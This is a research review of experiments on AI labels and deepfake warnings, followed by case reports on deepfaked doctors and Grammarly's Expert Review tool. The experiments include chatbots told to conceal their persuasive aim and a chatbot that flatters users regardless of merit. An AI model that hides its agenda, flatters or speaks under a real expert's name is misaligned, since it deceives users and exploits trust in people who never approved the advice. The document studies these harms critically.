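AI labels have done no better at reducing persuasion by chatbots. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Without a label, the conversation moved their support by 12.6 points out of 100. With a card before the chat and a banner throughout saying that AI generated the content, it moved their support by 13.1 points. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants had noticed the label, since 97.8% of them recalled it afterwards.

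Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one. This is a good explanation for the chatbot result, but it can't explain the result with written arguments. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, only 31% of readers who saw no label thought AI had written the text, so the label was new information to most people who saw it. They probably ignored it because they could judge the argument for themselves.

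Vague disclaimers are also weak because people don't take them in. In a German experiment, 508 people read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them also saw a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The warning did not significantly affect how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. More than half of the 508 participants failed a check on whether they had taken in what they were told about the sources, but excluding them did not change the result.

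### Labels that tell people something new

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its aim. In this group, the conversation moved support by 6.3 points, about half as much as without the instructions. Participants argued back more in their own minds and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favored stronger penalties against it.

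The researchers can't tell which part of the notice did this. Learning that a chatbot has orders to conceal its purpose might put people off, whatever the purpose was. People also saw the notice only once, and might pay less attention to it by the tenth time. The remaining 6.3 points aren't necessarily a failure, because the chatbot argued with facts and evidence, and a sensible person can accept a good argument from someone with an agenda.

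Even so, the contrast between the two notices is the most useful result in this field for anyone designing a label for an imitated expert. Customers of Dr. Varga's persona may already realise that they are typing to software, but they may not know that Dr. Varga has never seen its answers.

However, new information doesn't always help. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. The analysis covered 2,610 people. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Another warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third added that this could harm relationships. These two warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending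 on the kind of trust, but did not significantly reduce people's belief that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see an AI system without reducing its influence, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. The stronger warnings lowered people's sense of being right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and the confidence intervals reach about 0.20, so the effect on judgment could be as large as the effect on trust. Every participant also talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment could not measure how much influence there was to remove.

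The notices in the two chatbot experiments revealed different kinds of information. One disclosed a campaign's instructions, which applied to the conversation the participant was about to have. The other warned that a chatbot "may" flatter people, a general tendency that participants could easily suppose affected others. Participants may also have been reluctant to discount the flattery because it was pleasant and because doing so could mean accepting blame for a quarrel.

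### Pictures and the wording of a label

AI labels have a clearer effect on belief when the content is a picture. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. After an unrelated task, participants rated how strongly they believed the claim the image implied. The table gives the change in belief compared with an unlabelled post, in standard deviations.

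| What the label told people | Change in belief |
|---|---|
| AI generated the media | −0.14 |
| Someone altered, manipulated or fabricated the media | −0.27 |
| The post is false, according to independent fact-checkers | −0.23 |
| AI generated the image, and it could mislead people | −0.34 |
| Someone edited or digitally altered the image, and it could mislead people | −0.28 |

The first three labels come from one experiment and the last two from the other, so small differences between the two sets mean little. Within the first experiment, the word "manipulated" reduced belief significantly more than "AI-generated" did. The plain AI label also had little effect on whether people said they would share the post, "like" it or look for more information.

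Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) likewise report that AI labels lower perceived accuracy but have limited other effects (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*).

A label probably matters more for a picture than for an argument because a picture's value as evidence depends on how it was made. A photograph of an arrest is a reason to believe that the arrest happened, and a viewer who learns that software made the picture loses that reason. Learning who wrote an argument for paying college athletes doesn't make the argument any better or worse. Advice in a cloned voice falls in between. The aspirin paragraph gives reasons that a reader could in principle check, but most readers rely on it because they think a cardiologist said it.

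### Deepfakes with a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a deepfake still influences viewers who are told beforehand that it is fake. In the first two experiments, with 175 and 275 participants, the video showed a fictional local official in a bar, where he appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third, with 223 participants, a vegan influencer appeared to confess that someone had seen her eating meat. Before watching, some viewers read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake" and that deepfakes can show people saying things they never said.

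Participants then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". Anyone who knew the confession was fake and had no other evidence should have answered 0. In the first two experiments, a comparison group saw footage in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

| Experiment | No warning | Warned that this video was a deepfake | Accepted the warning | Incriminating words covered |
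|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, bribe | Not tested | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.40 |
| 2, bribe | 2.14 | 0.62 | 0.43 | −0.29 |
| 3, eating meat | 2.00 (real footage) | 1.04 | 0.67 | Not tested |

Viewers who accepted the warning still leaned towards guilt. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 people explained their verdict by pointing to what Carter said in the video. (The figure of 0.43 in the second experiment includes some people who had seen only a general warning about deepfakes.)

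The warnings considerably reduced the deepfake's influence. In the second experiment, the specific warning removed about 63% of the difference between viewers who saw the unlabelled deepfake and those who couldn't hear the confession. But much of the influence remained, even among people who said they knew the video was fake.

Part of this may have innocent explanations. The researchers grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" answers together, so some of the people counted as accepting the warning may only have suspected it was true, and someone half-convinced by a warning can reasonably give the video some weight. Carter and the scandal were also invented. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may have lost track of which parts of the fiction they were supposed to believe, although no participant's written explanation mentioned such confusion.

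General warnings reduced the influence of genuine footage as well as deepfakes. A notice that deepfakes exist did not make people more likely to think the video was fake, but it lowered guilt ratings from 2.14 to 0.73 for the deepfake and from 2.18 to 1.49 for genuine footage of the same confession. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such notices. A hospital that issued one about deepfaked doctors would probably reduce the influence of Dr. Varga's real videos too.

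In a follow-up experiment reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) had 1,250 people in the United Kingdom read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman saying she had seen a local politician at the wheel. A voiceover introduced her either as "Dr Anjali Patel", a respected family doctor, or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Some viewers first read a warning that the video was probably a deepfake and its content "likely to be false".

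People blamed the politician more when the witness was a doctor rather than a socialite, although a medical degree doesn't help anyone recognise a driver. The warning reduced blame of the politician in both cases, but more with the doctor, where it explained about 6% of the variation in guilt ratings, compared with 1% with the socialite. So a warning can remove some of the credibility that a title adds. But even viewers who saw the warning and heard about the fraud convictions blamed the politician more than people who had watched no video.

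The warning didn't mention the voiceover, but viewers who saw the warning also found the voiceover less reliable, especially when it praised the witness. A notice about a fake recording of Dr. Varga might similarly lead people to doubt true statements about her training.

Viewers may stop believing a deepfake before their opinion of the person in it recovers. PsyPost describes research on fabricated videos of politicians in which fact-checks made people less likely to think the footage was real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Viewers' negative feelings toward the politicians had largely faded by the end of the week. Warnings designed to teach media literacy had almost no effect. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief on Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, recommends supplementing labels with media literacy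 education. The result for warnings is discouraging for that recommendation, although a short warning is a poor substitute for a course.

In the experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky and by Spearing and colleagues, all the warnings came before the video. People deceived by a real deepfake usually learn the truth later, and research on the sleeper effect suggests that corrections made after viewing can wear off.

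### Trust in the speaker and belief in the message

Labels appear to have a larger effect when researchers ask people about the speaker. The German researchers who tested the sunscreen disclaimer ran a second experiment, in which 1,059 people read the same information from either a chatbot or a scientist called "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". On seven-point scales, people rated the scientist more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11) and the scientist's information more credible (5.38 against 4.96). The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to think of machines as objective.

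The difference is about half a point, and a company could try to gain it by putting a scientist's name on its chatbot. But the participants rated only trust and credibility, and never had to decide whether to buy the sunscreen.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the label. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) asked 199 people in the United Kingdom to imagine that a man called Robert was considering a fictional stomach medicine. Participants read an argument for the medicine and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely Robert was to take it.

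| Source of the argument | Estimated chance that Robert takes the medicine |
|---|---|
| A medical doctor | 76.8 |
| An average UK citizen | 71.2 |
| An AI trained on medical data | 57.3 |
| AI | 55.8 |

Teigen and colleagues found a gap of almost 20 points between the doctor and the medical AI, while Gallegos and colleagues found a gap of 1 point between the human expert and the expert AI. One reason may be that Teigen and colleagues' participants were predicting someone else's reaction, and people may expect a label to sway others more than themselves. The topics also differed. An unknown medicine gives readers less to reason about than a policy on college sports, and half of the arguments about the medicine consisted of one patient's story, which offers little to assess.

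The doctor did not score significantly higher than the average citizen, so most of the gap is between people and machines. But the experiment had only about 50 participants per source, so it could easily have missed an advantage for the doctor.

Pooled results also depend on what researchers measure. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that covered 121 experiments and 53,977 people. AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behavior, but AI was worse at changing people's stated intentions. An experiment that measures only intentions could therefore make an AI label look more protective than it is.

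*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reviews research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss.

Labels can also affect whether people pay attention at all. Most experiments miss this effect because they require participants to read or watch everything. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment, with more than 1.8 million consumers, on advertisements featuring virtual influencers (AI-generated characters who promote products). Disclosing that the character was AI reduced clicks on links and the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, especially when the character looked very lifelike. But among consumers who had dealt with virtual influencers before, a disclosed character drew more engagement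 if it looked lifelike.

Three seconds of viewing is a poor measure of belief, but it matters for fraud, because a person who scrolls past a labelled video of Dr. Varga never hears the aspirin advice. If a label made a fifth of viewers leave and had no effect on the rest, it would still cut the number of people misled by a fifth. But it would also cut the audience for a good video the hospital had made with her approval.

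This gives honest companies a reason to dislike disclosure. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the campaign lost goodwill when people learned what its chatbot was trying to do, although a label saying only that the chatbot was AI did the campaign no harm. The dental experiment suggests that a practice could also keep more patients by hiding its use of an avatar, as long as nobody found out.

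### True posts and false posts

A good label would make people trust bad advice less without changing their trust in good advice. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images, so any drop in belief counted as an improvement. They mention other research in which the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate whether or not they were true, because people assumed that AI had made up the whole story.

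In an experiment in China in spring 2024, labelling had a worse effect, making accurate posts less credible and false posts more credible. The 433 participants rated the credibility of eight AI-written posts about food and health in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Half were accurate, and half repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice at the top warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

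The researchers suggest, but did not test, that people regard machines as objective and so give more credit to false claims that sound factual, while they feel the lack of a human expert's judgment in the accurate explanations. The researchers used only four false posts and picked ones that a trial group had found fairly unconvincing, so ratings had more room to rise than to fall. They know of no earlier study with the same pattern, and Wittenberg and colleagues' results for misleading images point the other way. It would be premature to conclude that AI labels generally make rumours more believable.

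Both patterns are possible, though, because an AI label contains no information about accuracy. People have to guess what it implies based on what they think of AI. Readers who distrust AI will believe a sound paragraph about salt less, and those who admire it may accept the mistake about aspirin.

### AI labels and non-endorsement notices

An AI label is also inadequate for an imitated expert because it discloses only how the content was made. A patient who hears Dr. Varga's voice needs to know whether she stands behind the advice. A non-endorsement notice states that the named expert did not say, review or approve the content, which can be true or false whether or not AI made it.

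| What the audience sees or hears | Would an AI label be true? | Would a non-endorsement notice be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Varga's replica reads a script she has approved | Yes | No |
| She corrects and signs an article that AI drafted | Yes | No |
| A persona she has licensed writes its own answers | Yes | Yes, unless she reviews them |
| A stranger uses her cloned voice to sell pills | Yes | Yes |
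| A human impressionist imitates her in an advertisement | No | Yes |

An AI label would apply to both the approved script and the fraudulent advertisement, so it can't help a patient tell them apart, and it wouldn't apply to the impressionist.

In the earlier illustration, a listener who couldn't tell Dr. Varga from the indiscriminate imitation should be about 64% confident in a claim the voice endorsed. If her approved recordings and the imitation's all carried an AI label, his confidence would stay at 64%. A truthful notice that she had approved the recording would raise his confidence to 90%, and a truthful notice that the recording came from the imitation would lower it to 50%.

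A notice that an expert didn't endorse a recording doesn't mean that its advice is wrong. Spearing and colleagues conflated the two when they warned viewers that a deepfake's content was likely to be false. That inference is fair when a fabricated witness makes an accusation. But if a stranger used Dr. Varga's voice to recommend a daily walk, patients would be mistaken to give up walking because she hadn't approved the recording.

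Nearly all the labels in these experiments disclosed only that AI was involved or that it could mislead people. The deepfake warnings came closest to a non-endorsement notice because they explained that such videos can show people saying things they never said, but they didn't indicate whether the person agreed with the words. Carter's words were also the only evidence against him, so a viewer who knew he hadn't spoken them had no evidence left. Medical advice can more easily remain believable, since a patient may read that Dr. Varga never made the recording and still think the advice sounds like something she would say.

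The experiments also did not use a real expert whose endorsement a notice could deny. Gallegos and colleagues' policy expert was unnamed, and Professor Schmidt and Dr. Patel were fictional. The studies therefore did not test how people respond when they have followed an expert's advice for years, hear a convincing imitation of that expert, and then read that the expert never said, reviewed or approved the message.

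## Case reports: deepfaked doctors selling treatments

People who fake a doctor's endorsement have no reason to disclose that it is fake. Fact-checkers have traced one British case from the day the victim heard about it to the day the videos were removed.

### A professor on TikTok

On 11 August 2025, a colleague at the University of Liverpool emailed David Taylor-Robinson to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok. Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor who studies inequality, did not use the platform. *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes what he found there.

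Someone had altered genuine recordings of him, from a Public Health England conference (held in 2017, according to eWeek) and a parliamentary committee, to make him appear to discuss the menopause. The most popular video was about "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom in which a woman who is too hot at night sticks a leg out from under the blanket. At the end, the fake professor recommended a probiotic from Wellness Nest, a US supplement company. He said that women he worked with often slept better within weeks, and pointed viewers to a link in his profile. The real professor is not a menopause expert, so the clinical experience described in the video was invented, as was the opinion.

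The same account had posted eight fake videos of Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England, apparently based on a talk at the same conference. Another video seemed to be a crude deepfake of the Russian economist Natalia Zubarevich discussing the menopause in a mixture of American and British accents.

TikTok first told the university that it had found no violations. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported the videos themselves. Within days TikTok agreed that the videos broke its rules, but only limited their visibility. Full Fact heard about the case from the Health Foundation, a charity that funds its health work. TikTok banned the account after Full Fact emailed the company on 24 September, 44 days after the colleague's message, and blamed a moderation error for the delay. By then, the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views.

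Full Fact found similar videos on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube. Google said it had labelled the ones on a YouTube account as altered or synthetic. Experiments on deepfake warnings suggest that these labels would only partly reduce the videos' influence. Meta said it removes harmful misinformation, but Full Fact could see no action against the posts it had flagged. X had not replied when the investigation came out.

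It isn't clear who made the videos. Wellness Nest pays affiliates who bring it customers through links, and some of the links on these accounts contained what looked like referral codes. The company told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated". It did not answer when asked whether the links belonged to its affiliate scheme or had produced any sales. It also did not comment on a blog that explained how to use deepfakes to earn money from the company, including how to choose people to impersonate and how to avoid detection.

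Affiliate schemes suit this kind of fraud whether or not the company knows about it. The affiliate earns money from each sale and can stay anonymous, while the company can say it never approved the claim.

### Patients who came to ask

Doctors in Taiwan have seen some people who believed such videos. For the Taiwan FactCheck Center report *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled*, Wei-Ting Chen interviewed several senior hospital physicians whose faces and voices scammers had copied from interviews, speeches and broadcasts.

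One of them, the glaucoma specialist Da-Wen Lu, first found his identity being used to market miracle eye drops in 2022. In March 2026, scammers used several AI-edited versions of him to promote supplements. Many of his patients bought the products, then brought them to his clinic to ask whether they should take them.

Lu's hospital held press conferences and reported the scams to the police, but the scams continued. The fact-checkers looked up three websites that sold the same products under his name. All three were registered for one year, two in China and one in Arizona, and used privacy services that hid who ran them.

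Jin-Shing Chen, chief of surgery at National Taiwan University Hospital, estimates that more than a dozen campaigns have used his name. In one video, he appeared to recommend herbal lozenges for reversing pulmonary fibrosis, scarring of the lungs, and to offer NT$100,000 of his own money to make them cheaper. The news anchor beside him was also a deepfake. He has put up a large notice outside his clinic that reads "I do not sell medicine." At Taipei Veterans General Hospital, whose superintendent is another victim, telephone staff tell callers that its doctors don't sell medicine online.

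These non-endorsement notices have an advantage over a label on a video because a single sentence covers every fake, including those the doctor has never seen. But a notice reaches only people who visit or call, and a doctor who endorses some products couldn't truthfully use it.

In a similar case in New Zealand, a stranger warned the eye surgeon Divya Perumal in May 2026 about a Facebook advertisement made to look like a television interview. The advertisement appeared to show her describing a treatment of her own for glaucoma, cataracts and dementia. Eye surgeons can already treat cataracts by replacing the lens, so a viewer who believed the advertisement might put off an operation that works.

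Perumal contacted the police, the national online safety agency and her professional bodies, according to *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post that draws on her published account. She also tried to report the advertisement to Meta, but the reporting process required a web address for the post, and this paid advertisement didn't have a conventional one. Pelley's *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (2026) likewise found no clear way for doctors in Canada to have such videos removed.

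Deepfakes can fool even people who know the doctor. A friend of Taylor-Robinson's said that his own wife almost believed the video until their daughter told her it was fake. The television doctor Sanjay Gupta told CNN that fakes of him had deceived some of his acquaintances, according to Axios. In Belgium, University Hospital Ghent warned the public about fake videos of its doctors, and a physician's relative believed one, according to *That Doctor Selling You a Miracle Pill Online?* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. These anecdotes can't show how often familiarity fails, because nobody reports the cases where an acquaintance spotted the fake at once.

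### Copied doctors and invented ones

The term "physician deepfake" can refer to either a copy of a real doctor or an invented one. *Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026) lists both "AI impersonation" and "AI physicians" among its keywords. An invented doctor, like the unnamed "cardiologist" in the heart-health example, can borrow credibility only from the profession.

Videos of invented doctors seem to be mass-produced. In June 2026, the Taiwan FactCheck Center and the country's National Institute of Cyber Security analysed 74 YouTube channels that regularly published videos of AI-generated doctors. The thumbnails almost always showed white coats, and nearly two-thirds of the channels had names made from the same few words. Fifteen channels switched overnight from health to subjects such as welfare payments and war, which suggests that their operators wanted views, whatever the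 topic.

Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, found a similar pattern on TikTok. Most of the accounts with AI-generated doctors didn't openly sell anything, but several had far more than the 10,000 followers TikTok requires for creator payments. A white coat may therefore be enough to attract an audience, but it may not be necessary. In *Visual Authority and the Rhetoric of Health Misinformation*, Zarei, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found that clinical settings were rare in 152 videos about nutrition and supplements, which much more typically showed a confident person speaking alone in a studio or at home.

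If the makers of copies wanted a specialist's reputation, they would presumably choose people whose expertise matched the product. They often didn't.

| Person copied | Real field | What the fake promoted or discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Divya Perumal | Glaucoma and cataract surgery | A cure for glaucoma, cataracts and dementia |
| Da-Wen Lu | Glaucoma | Eye drops, and later heart supplements |
| Wei-Ming Chen, the Taipei superintendent | Orthopedic surgery | Pain creams, nasal sprays and kidney supplements |
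| David Taylor-Robinson | Children's public health | A probiotic for the menopause |
| Natalia Zubarevich | Economics | The menopause |

The bottom two rows suggest that some makers just want good footage of someone who looks authoritative. Few viewers of the thermometer leg video can have heard of the Liverpool public health professor shown in it. The comments Full Fact quotes are about the symptom and the price, and none mentions him. To these viewers, he was probably little different from an invented doctor.

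Suppose a fake video of Dr. Varga earns 10 points more trust, out of 100, than a video of an invented cardiologist, but only from people who already know of her. If 5% of viewers know of her, her name raises average trust by half a point, but if a seller can aim the video at readers of her column, it raises average trust by the full 10. A real name therefore helps a seller most when the doctor is famous, like Gupta, or when the audience includes the doctor's own patients, as in Lu's case.

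Deepfakes of real doctors are also harder to catch by looking up the name. A viewer who searches for Perumal will find a qualified eye surgeon, while a search for an invented doctor should find nobody. After the fact-checkers exposed an AI-generated "Dr. Chen Chih-Ming" in November 2025, Taiwan's health ministry said it would explore ways to require online medical videos to identify the physicians in them. Such a rule could expose invented doctors, but a deepfake of Lu would pass unless someone also confirmed that Lu had approved the video.

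A real doctor who is deepfaked can report the video or hold a press conference. Sellers can avoid this by inventing a doctor, which also lets them choose the face. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which AI doctors who looked older earned more trust.

### The American Medical Association's principles

The AMA responded to cases like these in 2026 with seven principles for lawmakers and companies. Besides the ban on deceptive impersonation and the rules on consent, they would make a physician's name, likeness and voice protected interests that an employer or software supplier can't treat as its own property. Advertisers would have to verify a doctor's authorisation before using their identity to market health products. Platforms, hospitals and AI companies would share responsibility for preventing misuse,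 with clear labels and rapid removal. A federal agency would investigate, seek penalties and order corrections.

The AMA argues that existing privacy, employment and intellectual property laws don't deal adequately with deepfakes in medicine. Its chief executive, John Whyte, calls the fakes a public health and safety crisis because they undermine patients' trust and can steer people towards harmful care. Narang reports in *American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk* that Shannon Curtis, who directs policy development at the AMA's centre for digital health, says doctors' names have also appeared on academic papers they had no part in. The AMA's principles have no legal force, but it wants legislators to make them binding.

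One principle holds that physicians should not have to monitor or enforce their own protection. In the British case, a professor and his children had to report the videos, and the ban came only after a charity and a fact-checker intervened. Requiring platforms to act quickly would help most here, because platforms are easier to identify than the people who make the videos. Penalizing the makers would do less in a case like Lu's, where nobody knows who runs the websites.

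The principles would also prohibit AI-generated content from using health professional titles. This would cover invented doctors, which a right over one's own likeness would not. Read literally, it would also stop a hospital's replica of Dr. Varga from introducing her as a doctor, even if she had approved every word. That conflicts with the AMA's support for consensual uses and with its view, reported in Henry's *Deepfake “doctors” are a problem*, that the technology has documented advantages for medical education. An exception for content that a licensed doctor has reviewed would resolve the conflict.

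### Views, followers and buyers

These cases show that people make such videos, how they make them, and that some patients buy the products. The available figures give much less information about how common the videos are or how much damage they do.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More than 365,000 views of one video | Full Fact | Only viewers who stayed to the end heard about the product |
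| "Hundreds" of deepfakes of doctors and academics | Narang, citing Full Fact | Full Fact's own report gives no total |
| "Millions of views" | Henry, for the AMA | Henry gives no source |

*From Doctors to Healers* (2026), a Maldita.es investigation of AI-made health posts on Facebook, identified 232 accounts with a combined 81.5 million followers. The number of people who saw the advice could be far smaller, because one person can follow dozens of these accounts without reading any of their posts.

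Different reports may also describe the same fake. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes a video in which a public health expert appears to promote menopause supplements. The report cites Full Fact's investigation, and the video may belong to the same series.

Views are a poor guide to sales. If 5% of the 365,000 views of the thermometer leg video reached the recommendation, and one in a thousand of those led to a purchase, the video produced about 18 orders. If half reached it and one in twenty of those led to a purchase, it produced about 9,100. Full Fact's investigation doesn't rule out either number, and neither Full Fact nor Wei-Ting Chen says how much money buyers lost in total.

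There is even less evidence of physical harm. Lu and Jin-Shing Chen say some of the products seem to contain little more than saline or flavoured starch, but nobody can be sure they are safe because their ingredients are unclear and the factories that make them are unknown. Jin-Shing Chen worries more about patients, including some with cancer, who delay proper treatment because they believe an advertisement. This is a credible warning from a surgeon who meets such patients, but the article doesn't report how many there are or what happened to them.

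Known cases are not a representative sample either. Whyte suspects that doctors under-report fakes out of embarrassment, and a doctor without Taylor-Robinson's contacts might never have reached a fact-checker. Clinics see patients who believed a fake and came to ask about the treatment, but not viewers who scrolled past or buyers who never mentioned their purchase.

It should be possible to get better numbers. TikTok could count how many viewers watched as far as the recommendation and then opened the profile, and a company that uses referral codes could count the orders from each account. The AMA wants the federal agency to publish an annual report on health-related impersonation and how well removal works. Clinics like Lu's could start sooner by recording each patient who brings in a product, what it cost and whether the patient had stopped any treatment. These records would provide a minimum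 count of buyers and the first systematic evidence of harm.

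## Case reports: products that give advice under an expert's name

Nobody has identified the people who made David Taylor-Robinson appear to recommend a probiotic. Expert Review, by contrast, came from a well-known company, and its help pages said the experts had no connection with it. The problem with products like this is that they imply an expert's endorsement without forging it.

### Editing advice from Stephen King

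Grammarly (2025), which sells software for correcting and improving prose, announced a set of AI tools for students and professionals on 18 August 2025. Tom's Guide's *Grammarly just added 9 AI agents* counted one of them, Expert Review, among the most useful. In a press release, Grammarly suggested that a marketing director could use Expert Review to check a product announcement. More than six months later, on 4 March 2026, *Wired* reported that the tool's experts were real people who had nothing to do with the product.

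The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the investigative journalist Julia Angwin later filed describes what subscribers saw for $12 a month. After a user submitted a piece of writing, the software displayed the messages "finding experts to review your piece" and "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", the second with a summary of her career. Her name then appeared beside specific passages, with comments such as "Sharpen the opening". A user who clicked on a comment got a longer suggestion, described as "inspired" by the expert, and could press a button to insert sample text into the draft.

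The living experts included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and Julie Brill, a former commissioner of the FTC. The dead included Carl Sagan, the feminist author bell hooks and, according to eWEEK's *Grammarly’s AI Expert Review Sparks Backlash Over Consent*, the historian David Abulafia, who had died that January.

Grammarly's software chose which expert's name users saw, so experts had trouble finding out whether it was using theirs. *The Verge* had found Kaitlyn Tiffany of *The Atlantic* in the product, but when she pasted in her own articles, one after another, her name never appeared, according to an extract in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. When complaints began, the company offered to remove anyone who emailed a special address, which was little use to people who didn't know the product included them.

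In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, the technology journalist Casey Newton describes trying the tool on a colleague's report of a protest at OpenAI. Under the name of John Carreyrou, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, it suggested opening with sensory imagery, such as "a chant echoing off glass towers", and cited his book *Bad Blood* as the inspiration. Newton thought the advice bland. Under the name of the journalist Kara Swisher, it recommended a digression that he thought the draft didn't need. Newton tested only a couple of drafts and was already angry with the company, but he knows how Swisher edits, and he found the advice under her name nothing like the blunt suggestions she gives him.

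The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* reports that Angwin found something worse, a suggestion under her name to add an anecdote about a fictional person. She called this a deception that could end a journalist's career. Like the aspirin line in Dr. Varga's cloned recording, it is a specific mistake that the named expert would have struck out at once. A working reporter would probably ignore the suggestion, but a student might follow it, and Grammarly was marketing these tools to students.

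### The defence that the work is public

Alex Gay, a vice president at Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, said that Expert Review did not claim the experts' endorsement or direct participation, and that they appeared in it because their published works were publicly available and widely cited. The company also had a disclaimer that mentions of experts "do not indicate any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement". The experts' names appeared right beside the user's text, but Newton found the disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page where the company promised "insights from leading professionals, authors, and subject-matter experts".

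Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, later defended the feature as attribution. He argued on the podcast *Decoder* that people who publish online want others to use their work and credit them, and that giving credit means using a name. The host, Nilay Patel, whose own name had been in the product, replied that having a model make something up and putting his name on it was not attribution, but Mehrotra would not accept the distinction. CJR's *Natural Writer* (2026) prints part of the exchange.

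Patel was right, because an attribution points to something the person wrote or said, which a reader can look up. A user could check whether Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* opens with vivid details. But Carreyrou had never read the draft about the protest, and his book contains no view on how that draft should begin.

A commenter on Language Log, J.W. Brewer, made a better case for this kind of product than the company did. Brewer thought a business should be free to edit documents by the rules in Strunk and White's style guide, and to mention the authors, without paying their heirs, since nobody owns the rules. That seems correct, and it would cover a tool that applied Angwin's published advice and cited it. However, customers can check a Strunk and White correction against the printed rule, whereas Expert Review's advice was a guess at what Angwin would say about a text she had never seen. Brewer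 also noted that "inspired by" conventionally means the person named has not given authorisation, but conceded that the public may not always understand this.

Newton raises a harder problem for the critics, which is that anyone can ask an ordinary chatbot to edit a text as he would, and it will comply without his permission or even a disclaimer in small print. He still thinks Expert Review was worse, though by less than he would like, because the company chose real people, had a model make up advice in their names and charged for it. Another difference is that someone who types Newton's name into a chatbot knows where the name came from, whereas Expert Review's users hadn't asked for Angwin. The message that the software was finding experts also gave them a reason to think she had some role.

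### The withdrawal and Angwin's lawsuit

Superhuman announced on 11 March 2026 that it was disabling the feature, and Angwin sued the same day. Mehrotra told Times Higher Education (*Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*, 2026) that the announcement came before the lawsuit. He apologised, said the tool had "very little usage" and promised a redesigned version. He also said the legal claims were without merit and that the company would fight them.

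In her complaint, Angwin seeks to represent everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent, a group she estimates at hundreds of people or more. Three of her four claims concern the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Two are under California law and one is under New York law. The fourth claim, unjust enrichment, is an alternative in case the others fail. She asks the court to declare the practice unlawful, forbid it, and award damages and the profits Superhuman made from the names.

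This approach avoids the company's main defence. Schneider explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that copyright law concerns whether a company copied someone's work, while the right of publicity concerns the commercial use of someone's identity. Anyone can read Angwin's articles, which may help the company on copyright, but that doesn't give it permission to sell advice under her name.

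The complaint alleges that the experts lost control of their names and received no payment. Neither allegation depends on the quality of the advice. The complaint also raises the possibility that a user could follow "Angwin's" advice, get a bad grade and blame her. This is the harm closest to borrowed credibility, but the complaint names nobody to whom it happened. LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) quotes Angwin as saying that the edits made sentences "worse, more complex".

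The complaint alleges that subscriptions including the tool brought in millions of dollars, while Mehrotra says hardly anyone used it. Both could be right, because the same subscriptions also covered plagiarism checks, rewriting and other features. To work out what the names were worth, the court would need to know how many people subscribed, or stayed subscribed, because of them.

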